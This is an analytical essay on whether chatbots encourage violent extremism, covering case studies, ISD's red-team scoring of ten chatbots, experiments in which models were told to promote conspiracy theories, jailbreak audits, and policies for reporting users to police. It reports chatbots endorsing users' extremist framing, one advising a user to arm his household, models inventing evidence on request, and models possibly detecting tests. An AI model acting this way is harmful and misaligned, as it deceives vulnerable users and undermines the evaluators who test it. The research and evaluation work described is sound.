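Chail's case best supports the view that chatbots push people toward violence. His messages with the chatbot Sarai are on record, a prosecution expert thought they may have strengthened his intentions, and Sarai reassured him when he asked about acting sooner. Without Sarai, he would plausibly have been less sure of himself and might have waited or given up. But he had already spent months preparing, so the evidence does not show that he would have stayed home.

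Taylor's case is better evidence that a chatbot can supply the subject of a grievance, but it involves severe illness and no ideology. The French teenager's case is the most relevant to extremism, but the claim that ChatGPT influenced him comes from the defense. Tumbler Ridge could become the most important case if the full logs show ChatGPT feeding the shooter's grievances before she had a plan. The Las Vegas attack hardly supports the idea that chatbots encourage violence, since the public evidence shows a man looking up information.

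If Sarai's approval helped Chail get as far as the castle, then its remark that his purpose was to live should also count as part of the reason he surrendered. Counting a chatbot's words as a cause only when they do harm would be inconsistent. Chatbots' net effect is the number of attacks they help bring about minus the number they prevent, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

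## Whether simulated conversations predict effects on real people

Suppose Elevate's judges fail a chatbot because it told a simulated dairy farmer that officials only listen when they are frightened. The farmer isn't real, so the reply harmed no one. We can conclude that the chatbot is dangerous only if we assume that it would write much the same thing to a real farmer, that he would believe it, and that the belief would make him more likely to hurt someone.

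### The closest comparable study

ISD ran the study most like Elevate, with a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute. Two analysts posed as users and talked to 10 chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate. For each subject they played three kinds of user:

- Priming: the user is curious or aggrieved but does not yet hold extremist views.
- Reinforcement: the user already holds such views and wants them confirmed.
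- Behavioral escalation: the user is thinking about acting on them.

Each analyst had nine conversations with every chatbot, for a total of 180 conversations of 10 messages each. The analysts opened with two fixed messages and then improvised from a script. They scored every reply, including those in each other's conversations, from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). ISD calls a reply higher-risk if it scored at least 4, meaning it clearly reinforced harmful beliefs or hostility, or did worse.

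| Chatbot | Type | Higher-risk replies out of 180 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | Fringe | 162 | 4.2 |
| Nomi | Companion | 22 | 2.2 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 14 | 1.9 |
| Replika | Companion | 6 | 2.2 |
| Character.AI | Companion | 5 | 1.6 |
| Meta AI | General-purpose | 3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 2 | 1.4 |
| Grok | General-purpose | 2 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 0 | 1.4 |
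| Claude | General-purpose | 0 | 1.1 |

Arya comes from Gab, a social network that far-right extremists use, and 90% of its replies were higher-risk. The other nine chatbots, which ISD calls mainstream, produced 54 higher-risk replies out of 1,620, or one in 30. Nomi and Gemini produced 36 of the 54. Among the remaining seven chatbots, one reply in 70 was higher-risk.

The mainstream chatbots look worse if replies that accept the user's framing without challenging it are counted as failures. About 20% of their replies did this, and most replies of this kind scored only 2 or 3. A low score also doesn't mean that a reply was good. For example, when an analyst made a hostile remark about Jews and the war in Gaza, Replika thanked the analyst for a pair of jeans.

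The mainstream chatbots were also no more careful with users who were thinking about acting. They gave 23 higher-risk replies to users in the priming stage, 12 in the reinforcement stage and 19 in the escalation stage.

ISD reports that no chatbot encouraged violence and that nearly all pushed back against it. But Arya came close to encouraging it. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes it telling a user worried about migrants to "arm your household now" and suggesting a patrol group of white men. ISD classifies such replies as paramilitarism, and Elevate's judges probably wouldn't pass them.

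More than half of the higher-risk replies endorsed or introduced a conspiracy theory. ISD counts adopting such a theory as radicalization, even if the person never supports violence. The rate at which mainstream chatbots nudge people toward violence must therefore be lower than one in 30.

ISD concludes that companion chatbots may be riskier than general-purpose ones, since three companions produced 33 of the 54 higher-risk mainstream replies. But one of the three, Nomi, produced 22 of those, and ISD had set up the companions' characters to be "judgement-free," "edgy" and loyal, among other traits. Some real users surely choose a similar personality, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the product from that of the personality ISD gave it.

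ISD tests nearly the same things as Elevate, so Jankowicz's claim that almost nobody else measures this risk is a little too strong for tests of chatbots' replies. Neither study measures the danger to users, so the claim understates that gap. ISD acknowledges that there is little data connecting conversations about extremism with what people go on to do.

### One risky reply in 30

A one-in-30 chance per reply can mean a much higher chance per conversation. If every reply had a one-in-30 chance of being higher-risk, whatever came before it, a conversation of 30 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one higher-risk reply (1 − (29/30)³⁰).

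The true figure is probably different because replies are not independent, partly because a person usually talks to one chatbot at a time and the chatbots differ. The same calculation with each chatbot's own rate gives 98% for Nomi and 28% for Grok. The average across the nine mainstream chatbots is 45%, well below 64%, because many of the risky replies come from Nomi and occur in conversations that already contain a risky reply.

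Bad replies also tend to cluster, so fewer conversations contain one than if they occurred at random, but those that do often contain several. After a mainstream chatbot had accepted the user's framing uncritically, it did so again in the next reply 39% of the time, about twice the overall rate. A chatbot bases each reply partly on its earlier ones, so a concession in one reply affects the next.

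ISD's totals don't show how clustered the higher-risk replies were. The 54 replies could have come from as few as 10 of the 162 mainstream conversations (6%) or as many as 50 (31%). If higher-risk replies occurred independently of one another, about 29% of these 10-reply conversations would have contained at least one.

However, a rate measured over 10 replies may understate the risk at the twentieth or thirtieth, because scores rose as the conversations went on. The average score for mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 for the first reply to 2.1 for the tenth, and Nomi's rose by 1.5 points. In one conversation, Nomi began by defending feminism and ended by saying it would no longer do so.

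The 180 replies per chatbot are also weaker evidence than 180 independent replies would be, because they come from only 18 conversations. A chatbot that gave a higher-risk reply in 10% of such conversations would still have a 15% chance of giving none in 18. ChatGPT and Claude gave no higher-risk replies, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that such replies are extremely rare.

None of these figures applies to ordinary use, such as asking for a recipe, which carries no comparable risk. The analysts raised hateful ideas in every conversation and pressed harder when they found a weakness.

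### Chatbots that persuade on request

Another way to test a chatbot is to tell it to persuade someone of something terrible and see whether it tries. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) did this for the AI safety organization FAR.AI in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, with topics including radicalization and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, and the researchers needed no tricks to get around its guardrails.

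This test is more relevant to a recruiter who wants a chatbot to spread propaganda than to a lonely man with a grievance, who doesn't ask a chatbot to radicalize him. Results can differ greatly between the two situations. In ISD's conversations, where nobody instructed the chatbot to persuade, only 8% of Gemini's replies were higher-risk.

Whether a model complies also depends on the topic. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where they instructed it to. Evidently, a model trained to refuse to promote terrorism may still argue that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks.

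The FAR.AI test records whether a model tries to persuade. To learn whether it succeeds, researchers need people.

### Experiments on people's beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a reasonable stand-in for extremist ideas. They often involve someone to blame, and ISD describes them as a bridge between vague grievances and extremist ideologies. Researchers can also correct a false belief before the participant goes home.

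*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its likelihood from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for or against it, and rated it again. The table shows how far the average rating moved.

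| Chatbot | Participants | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of a group of 1,272 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Part of the same group | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | Part of the same group | +20.9 | −18.5 |

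The chatbots raised belief about as effectively as they lowered it, and GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. One participant began 49% sure that the government was controlling people's behavior with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power, and the participant's certainty rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected the false claims.

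Unlike the other three models in the last group, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when instructed to promote it, and followed the instructions in only 21% of conversations. As a result, belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. This is good evidence that a developer can make a capable model resist such instructions.

The size of individual changes also differed in a way the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of participants whose chatbot argued against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those whose chatbot argued for it. Arguments against the theory led more people to abandon it more or less completely, while arguments for it more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it.

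Nobody knows how long the increase in belief would have lasted, because the researchers corrected it straight away. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19 points and left people more skeptical than they were at the start. Correcting them was right, but a real user misled by a chatbot gets no such correction.

How long an effect lasts is easier to study when the chatbot lowers belief. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited believers in conspiracy theories within days of two attacks. One experiment, with 472 participants, followed the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The other, with 1,042 participants, followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

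In both experiments, a conversation with a chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, and by about 6 points compared with a list of the known facts. In the Kirk experiment, the effect was somewhat larger among people who were more convinced at the start. This suggests that strong believers may still be persuadable, although no such pattern appeared in the Trump experiment.

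The results one to two months later were mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment, with 872 returning participants, found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, though belief in conspiracy theories in general was about 3 points lower. Costello and colleagues call the evidence of lasting effects suggestive, which seems right.

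### From belief to action

The Kirk experiment also asked about support for political violence, making it one of the few studies to directly address the foundation's subject. The conversations had no effect on that support, but it was close to the bottom of the scale in every group, so it had little room to fall. A sample of ordinary adults contains few people who approve of political violence, so a better test would have to recruit people who do.

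Another result suggests that changing someone's belief may not change what they do. In their last experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share the post. Claude and Grok had raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. When the chatbots argued against the theory, that share fell by 24 points.

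People may hold back from sharing falsehoods because doing so can damage their reputation. Someone who plans an attack in secret doesn't face that restraint, so this result is only mildly reassuring.

These experiments could overstate or understate the effect of ordinary chatbots on people at risk. The researchers told the chatbots to persuade and in most cases allowed them to invent evidence, instructions that ordinary chatbots don't have. The participants chose theories they were unsure about, so they were probably easier to persuade than people with firm opinions. On the other hand, they had only one short conversation with a chatbot they had no attachment to. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, and someone who treats a chatbot as a confidant probably trusts it a great deal. Frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less.

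### Whether the transcript predicts the effect

A benchmark is useful only if people who read a conversation can tell how it would affect the user. The conspiracy experiments offer a rough check of this, because an AI judge decided whether each chatbot had really tried to persuade, and the researchers knew how the participant's belief had changed.

The judge's decision was a good guide to whether belief rose or fell. In the experiment where GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, the judge found that it failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Belief fell by an average of 14 points in that 15% and rose in the rest. This is encouraging for Elevate, whose judges also assess whether a chatbot sides with a harmful idea.

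Factual accuracy was a poorer guide. In the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate, chatbots that promoted a theory still raised belief in it by 11 or 12 points in the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. Chatbots could mislead people by stating true facts without their context. Checking each sentence for errors would have missed many conversations that left people believing something false.

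None of this establishes that a failing conversation on Elevate would make an angry person more violent. But researchers could safely test part of that claim by recruiting people with minor grievances, such as a dispute with a landlord over a deposit, and randomly assigning them to chatbots with good or bad Elevate scores. Afterward, they could ask participants how angry they were and whether it would be fair to damage the landlord's property, then correct anything misleading the chatbots had said. If the low-scoring chatbots left people angrier and more approving of revenge, that would be evidence that Elevate scores predict some effects on real people.

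### Simulated users

The most basic problem with simulated users is that a chatbot can't change their minds. An analyst or AI system playing an angry man for 10 messages will probably stay angry, however good the replies are. Real people do respond to arguments, as the conspiracy experiments showed. A real farmer might calm down by the fourth message, or get bored and close the app. The test may therefore put more pressure on chatbots than most would face from the same person in real life.

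This also affects how to interpret rising risk over a conversation. When Nomi stopped defending feminism, the simulated user had persuaded the chatbot. The danger for a real user is that he would lose his last source of disagreement, but the transcript can't show how much that would matter to him.

Elevate's design addresses the risk of unrealistic conversations better than any other threat to its validity, thanks to the expert review that Windeler and Rice describe. It is less clear how well that review keeps the later messages realistic, since they depend on how the AI system plays its part. A good check would be to mix simulated conversations with real ones from consenting former extremists and ask practitioners to tell them apart. If the practitioners mostly couldn't, critics would have less reason to dismiss the results.

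Models might also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual. A simulated user who states his ideology in neat paragraphs and becomes a little more extreme with each message is not very convincing as a real person. Realistic prompts should make tests harder to detect, but Windeler and Rice describe no direct check for this problem in their account of the method.

### The product under test

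*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study, compared companies' consumer apps with their developer interfaces (APIs). The researchers made 420 attempts, each over several messages, to get ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI to produce content covered by the harms named in a Canadian online safety bill, including encouraging a child to self-harm.

The attempts succeeded 62% of the time through ChatGPT's developer connection and 38% of the time in its app. Steel and colleagues could not tell whether the app's filters or its models caused the difference, because the app ran different models, mostly a smaller one and sometimes a more powerful one. With Gemini, the attempts succeeded 62% of the time through the developer connection and 67% of the time in the app, so the app added no visible protection. In Meta AI's app, they succeeded only 5% of the time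 because a filter blocked most of them before the model could answer.

These were deliberate attacks, so the rates are weak evidence of how the products respond to someone who is upset. But they show that a score measured through the developer connection can make one company's app look much worse than it is and be about right for another's.

Results can also differ by language. Attempts on a newer Gemini model succeeded 77% of the time in English and 47% in French, so a chatbot's score in one language is an unreliable guide to how it responds to people who write in another.

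The tests also differ from real use because they leave out the chatbot's memory of earlier chats. ISD stopped every conversation after 10 messages, so its study, like Elevate, does not cover a grievance that develops over weeks. Memory could make a chatbot more dangerous if it keeps bringing up someone the user sees as an enemy, or safer if it takes into account that he mentioned a weapon in an earlier chat. Researchers could test this by giving the simulated user a history of earlier chats.

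### Judges and new versions

Even with good conversations, the scores depend on the judges. ISD's two analysts discussed their differences and consulted senior colleagues when necessary, but still disagreed on nearly 100 of the 1,800 replies. Their scores for these replies were one point apart and no higher than 3, and ISD averaged them. These disagreements hardly affect the count of higher-risk replies, which are those scoring 4 or above. However, agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement beforehand, because one analyst may have given in.

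Elevate's majority rule protects it from one judge's quirks, but even a unanimous panel can be wrong about the effect on users. Ten experts might all fail a chatbot for sympathizing too warmly with the farmer, even though that warmth kept him talking long enough to calm down. Only research on users could reveal that mistake.

Finally, the results go out of date quickly. ISD tested ChatGPT-5.1, but by the time Steel and colleagues ran their audit in May and June 2026, the ChatGPT app was running GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5. Newer versions are not necessarily safer. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT and Claude had improved while Gemini had become worse, and the McGill audit found no improvement in a newer Gemini release. Reliable AI judges would help Elevate keep up with new releases.

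## How a chatbot and its maker should respond to a violent grievance

When a user voices a violent grievance, a chatbot can reply in several ways, and its maker can suspend the account or tell the police. Stronger responses do more to stop a dangerous user, but they do more harm when the user was only venting. The table lists six responses, from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Who may benefit | Who may suffer by mistake | Evidence |
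|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | Students, journalists and people who are venting | Anyone at risk from a user whose violent idea goes unchallenged | Ordinary chatbots often side with users who are in the wrong |
| Answer but dispute the premise | Users who are still open to argument | Users whose complaint is accurate | Chatbots have lowered belief in conspiracy theories, but not support for violence |
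| Decline | Potential victims, if the answer would have helped an attacker | Researchers, novelists and content moderators | Little on whether a refusal changes anyone's intentions |
| Point to human help | Users in distress who would accept it | Users who wanted a conversation and got a phone number | A few small projects |
| Suspend the account | Potential victims, if the user has nowhere else to go | Harmless users who lose their account | The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account |
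| Tell the police | People the user has threatened | Harmless users who face an investigation | A few public cases and no error rates |

### What the chatbot can write back

A chatbot should give most people who bring up violence an ordinary answer. A student who asks why young Europeans joined the Islamic State, for example, should get a full explanation. OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it aims to allow factual, historical and educational questions about violence, while leaving out instructions that could help someone commit it.

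Chatbots tend to take the user's side, so an ordinary answer is riskier for the dairy farmer who thinks officials only listen when somebody frightens them. Disputing that belief is a better default. If he was never dangerous, the mistake does him little harm, since he has only had to read a counterargument. The debunking experiments by Costello and colleagues give some reason to think a counterargument could help, at least with his beliefs.

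The chatbot also has to consider that he may be right. If the ministry did treat his farm more harshly than his neighbors', a chatbot that denies it would mislead him and convince him that nobody will listen. The chatbot should therefore always argue against trying to frighten officials, but dispute his account of the facts only when it has good evidence.

Declining makes most sense when an answer could help an attacker, and OpenAI has recently broadened what it counts as such an answer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced in October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. The limit applies regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. A criminologist who studies how attackers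 obtain guns will have to use court records instead, which a would-be attacker could also use. The rule's main advantage is that ChatGPT doesn't have to guess whether a user is a researcher or a would-be attacker.

Suspending an account stops that product from making things worse, but doesn't address the grievance. The user may also move to a service with fewer safeguards. Kaye cites a 2025 New York University study which found that militant sympathizers moved to less regulated services such as Telegram when platforms tightened their moderation. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, so people it has misjudged may regain their accounts.

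### The censorship and privacy objections

Jankowicz asked Rice how she would answer people who call this kind of work censorship. The critics have a strong case, because nearly everyone who vents to a chatbot is harmless and people are entitled to be angry and unfair in private. A chatbot that treats students and journalists as suspects withholds information they need without making anybody safer.

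The privacy objection is at least as serious. A company can find its few dangerous users only by scanning the messages of a great many harmless ones, as OpenAI's automated systems already do. Robert Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that users will hold back or stop talking if they believe anything they write could trigger a police report. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that self-censorship could hide the people who most need help. Neither source measures how many people this would affect.

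Rice told Jankowicz that people disagree about the boundary, and that the most dangerous thing would be to avoid discussing when a model should refuse a request or reframe what a user has written.

That is a good answer to anyone who accuses the foundation of drawing the line in secret, but it doesn't answer the charge of censorship, because a rule that comes out of an open debate can still silence harmless people. Critics would want to know how often the chatbots that do well on Elevate also refuse or lecture people who are just venting, and Rice didn't give that figure.

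She could have given the stronger reply that Elevate's first criterion restricts only what the chatbot writes. If the farmer says he hates the ministry, the chatbot doesn't censor him by refusing to agree that somebody should frighten its staff. The censorship objection is stronger against refusing to give information, and strongest against reporting users to the police, which Elevate doesn't score.

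It also counts somewhat against reframing. Chatbots from a handful of companies talk to more than a billion people. If they all steered users away from opposing immigration whenever the opposition sounded angry, they would influence politics on a scale no newspaper has had. The simplest safeguard is for chatbots to argue against the violence without trying to change the user's political views.

### Passing people on to human help

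Elliot Taylor, the former youth worker who founded ThroughLine, told Kaye that if someone discloses a crisis and the AI shuts the conversation down, "no one knows that happened," and the person may still have no support. His company refers chatbot users in crisis to a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

The tool ThroughLine is discussing with the Christchurch Call would extend this to violent extremism. It would probably combine referrals to mental health services with a chatbot that experts help to train. In April the company was testing the technology but had not set a release date, and it does not appear to have launched the tool by early December 2026. Galen Lamphere-Englund, a counterterrorism adviser who represents the Call, hoped to offer the tool to moderators of gaming forums and to parents and caregivers.

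Taylor had not decided whether the tool would alert the authorities to dangerous users, but said any decision would take into account the risk of provoking them. A man who thinks the service might report him is less likely to use it, but if staff hear a specific threat and tell nobody, someone could die. The AI researcher Henry Fraser told Kaye that the tool's success will also depend on the quality of the follow-up. A volunteer who knows how to talk to suicidal callers may not know what to say to someone who believes immigrants have declared war on him.

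Two existing projects give some idea of what such chatbots can do. *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* (Champion, 2026) describes Aldous, a chatbot that the company Mythos Labs built to help people give up terrorism. In 2025 the company used it with 52 former members of terrorist groups in Indonesia and the Philippines. After three months, the company's internal data showed lower risk levels for 61% of them and higher levels for none.

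That is about 32 people, and some of them would probably have improved anyway, because they were already in rehabilitation programs. They also knew that administrators would see their conversations, which gave them a reason to sound reformed. We wouldn't learn much from counting later crimes either. In an American database of 629 people convicted of terrorism, about 3% reoffended, and none of the new offenses was terrorism. At that rate, one or two people in a group of 52 would reoffend, with or without a chatbot.

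In the trial, 80% of participants chose to talk to Aldous even though they knew about the monitoring. Monitoring evidently doesn't stop everyone from talking to a chatbot, though people in a rehabilitation program may feel less free to refuse than ordinary users do.

The other project is in France, where the prevention center CAPRI began as a service for families worried that a relative was radicalizing. Its chatbot gives information and refers people to professionals. About 50 people use it each month, and CAPRI thinks about a fifth of them genuinely need help. The other 40 or so lose little besides time, because the chatbot doesn't diagnose anyone and their conversations are anonymous.

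*The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) reports that chatbots remain largely untested in preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE). The practitioners in Blasiak's workshops all agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. They feared that a user could permanently give up on seeking help after one badly timed message, or after discovering that the "person" helping him was a chatbot.

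### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI described its process for dealing with threats in April:

1. Automated systems scan users' messages and behavior for signs of danger.
2. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on.
3. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts advise on the difficult ones.
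4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

Much of this was in place before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Gizmodo had already described how human reviewers checked flagged conversations and could report imminent threats. The shooter's conversations had not met the old threshold for referral. The important change is that OpenAI's April criteria allow a referral even if the user never states a target, method or time.

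Diab reports that OpenAI also promised the Canadian government that it would set up a direct line to the national police and review past cases again. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticized the April post for revealing little about how the detection system works.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. By comparison, authorities sent it 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the number of referrals is hard to interpret. The company didn't give earlier totals or say which countries were involved or how many cases led to charges. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

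In one of the clearest successes, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. Police checked on the woman and arrested him in May. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. An officer who read his messages saw them as rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The woman had also saved threatening messages he sent her, so the police did not have to rely on the chats alone.

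A Brazilian case is harder to judge. Authorities held a man for 54 days after OpenAI passed on information about conversations in which he allegedly planned to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. In the Florida case, the officer also received only one side of the conversation.

Without ChatGPT's replies, investigators can't tell whether a user was continuing a story that ChatGPT had started or whether ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI also has an interest in how its product looks, so it should send both sides of the conversation by default.

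### A million false alarms

Would-be attackers are so rare that even an excellent detector would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 100 of a billion users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The detector would produce 99 true alerts and about a million false ones, so only about one flagged user in 10,000 would be planning an attack.

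Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but at 15 minutes each, a million alerts would take 250,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 150 people. If the reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, about 94 would-be attackers and 10,000 harmless people would remain. The police would still investigate more than 100 harmless people for each dangerous one. To reach a ratio of about one to one, the reviewers would have to dismiss 99.99% of the false alarms.

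Reviewers would also have to reach the true alerts in time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI's reviewers as a tiny group that cannot keep up.

OpenAI makes referrals at a rate of roughly 800 a year, far fewer than in this example. Its staff could be very good at recognizing false alarms, or they could be missing many dangerous users. No one can tell which unless the company publishes what happened after each referral and how often it had seen and dismissed signs from people who later attacked someone.

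An alert is more likely to be correct when a company looks for a more common danger. If 100,000 users were planning to seriously hurt someone, the same detector would produce 99,000 true alerts and about a million false ones, so about one flagged user in 11 would be planning an attack. Threats against a former partner are much more common than plans for a massacre, and they give the police a particular person to protect. Reporting may therefore do more good in cases like the one in Florida than against terrorism.

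The harm from false alarms also depends on the response. If a million harmless people got a more careful reply and a helpline number, most of them wouldn't mind. If the police visited them instead, some would lose their jobs or their trust in the authorities, and a few visits might end violently. A company can reasonably use a sensitive detector to trigger mild responses, but it needs much stronger evidence before it calls the police.

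### Whether the law should require reports

Canadian law requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. After Tumbler Ridge, some people proposed a similar duty for AI companies that detect threats of violence. Diab opposes it because these companies would have to predict what someone will do from fragments of text, without knowing the person's medical history or whether they own a gun. He expects companies to report too much to avoid liability, which would leave the police to sort through the reports.

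Diab also notes that the police already knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's mental health crises and had once seized guns from her home. He is right that one more warning might have changed nothing. But if OpenAI had reported the conversations it knew about, the police could have considered them together with what they knew about the guns.

A possible compromise is an independent body of threat assessors that would receive companies' reports and decide which to pass to the police. Canada has a similar agency for banks' reports. Diab objects that this would still depend on companies scanning private conversations. It would, but OpenAI already scans them, and the assessors could keep many false alarms away from the police. They would do this best with access to police and firearms records, which would create another privacy problem.

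Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, takes a more cautious approach. *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, lists no duty to contact the police. Chatbot companies would instead have to publish their criteria for doing so, "if any," along with statistics on the reports they make. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. But the rule would require OpenAI to publish some of what its referral figure leaves out. Companies that break the law could face penalties of up to 3% of global revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater.

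Bill C-34 is stricter about the conversation itself. If a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available right then. Under the wording reproduced in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, companies must also reduce the risk that a chatbot will encourage such acts or use manipulative techniques that build an emotional attachment and may lead a user to withdraw from other people.

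The farmer's case could fall outside these rules because he hasn't said he intends to hurt anyone, and a chatbot that tells him the ministry is at war with farmers hasn't clearly encouraged violence. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown thinks the government will have to go further on sycophancy (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). That would bring the law closer to the foundation's concern, but it is hard to define how much agreement is too much. A company facing a large fine under a vague rule would probably make its chatbot refuse more often.

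Free-speech critics of the bill similarly worry that large fines will lead social media platforms to remove lawful posts, which MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) calls "censorship-by-proxy." The government's legal statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects. As of 5 December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to take up amendments in the new year. The biggest dispute is over barring children under 16 from social media, so the chatbot rules may get less scrutiny.

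US federal law lets companies share user data in an emergency but doesn't require it, as APPSO explains. On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies asking for stronger safeguards against gun violence. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they want chatbots to withhold information that could facilitate shootings, such as how to build an untraceable gun. They also want companies to have humans review high-risk conversations about firearms, refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams, publish their firearm policies in one place, and audit those policies.

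The prosecutors criticize OpenAI for having no mandatory policy of alerting the police to users who plan to harm others. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, but it wrote that rule itself and can change it at any time. The request sensibly includes the option of a mental health team, which gives reviewers somewhere to send a worrying case that doesn't justify a police visit.

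Their most debatable proposal is a "crisis protocol" for users who show an interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent. Once it started, a user could not end it by saying he was role-playing. Attackers can use that excuse, but a novelist may be telling the truth. The protocol would be reasonable if it meant the chatbot withheld gun advice and offered help for the rest of the conversation. It would be much harder to defend if it also locked the novelist out of his account or sent his name to the police.
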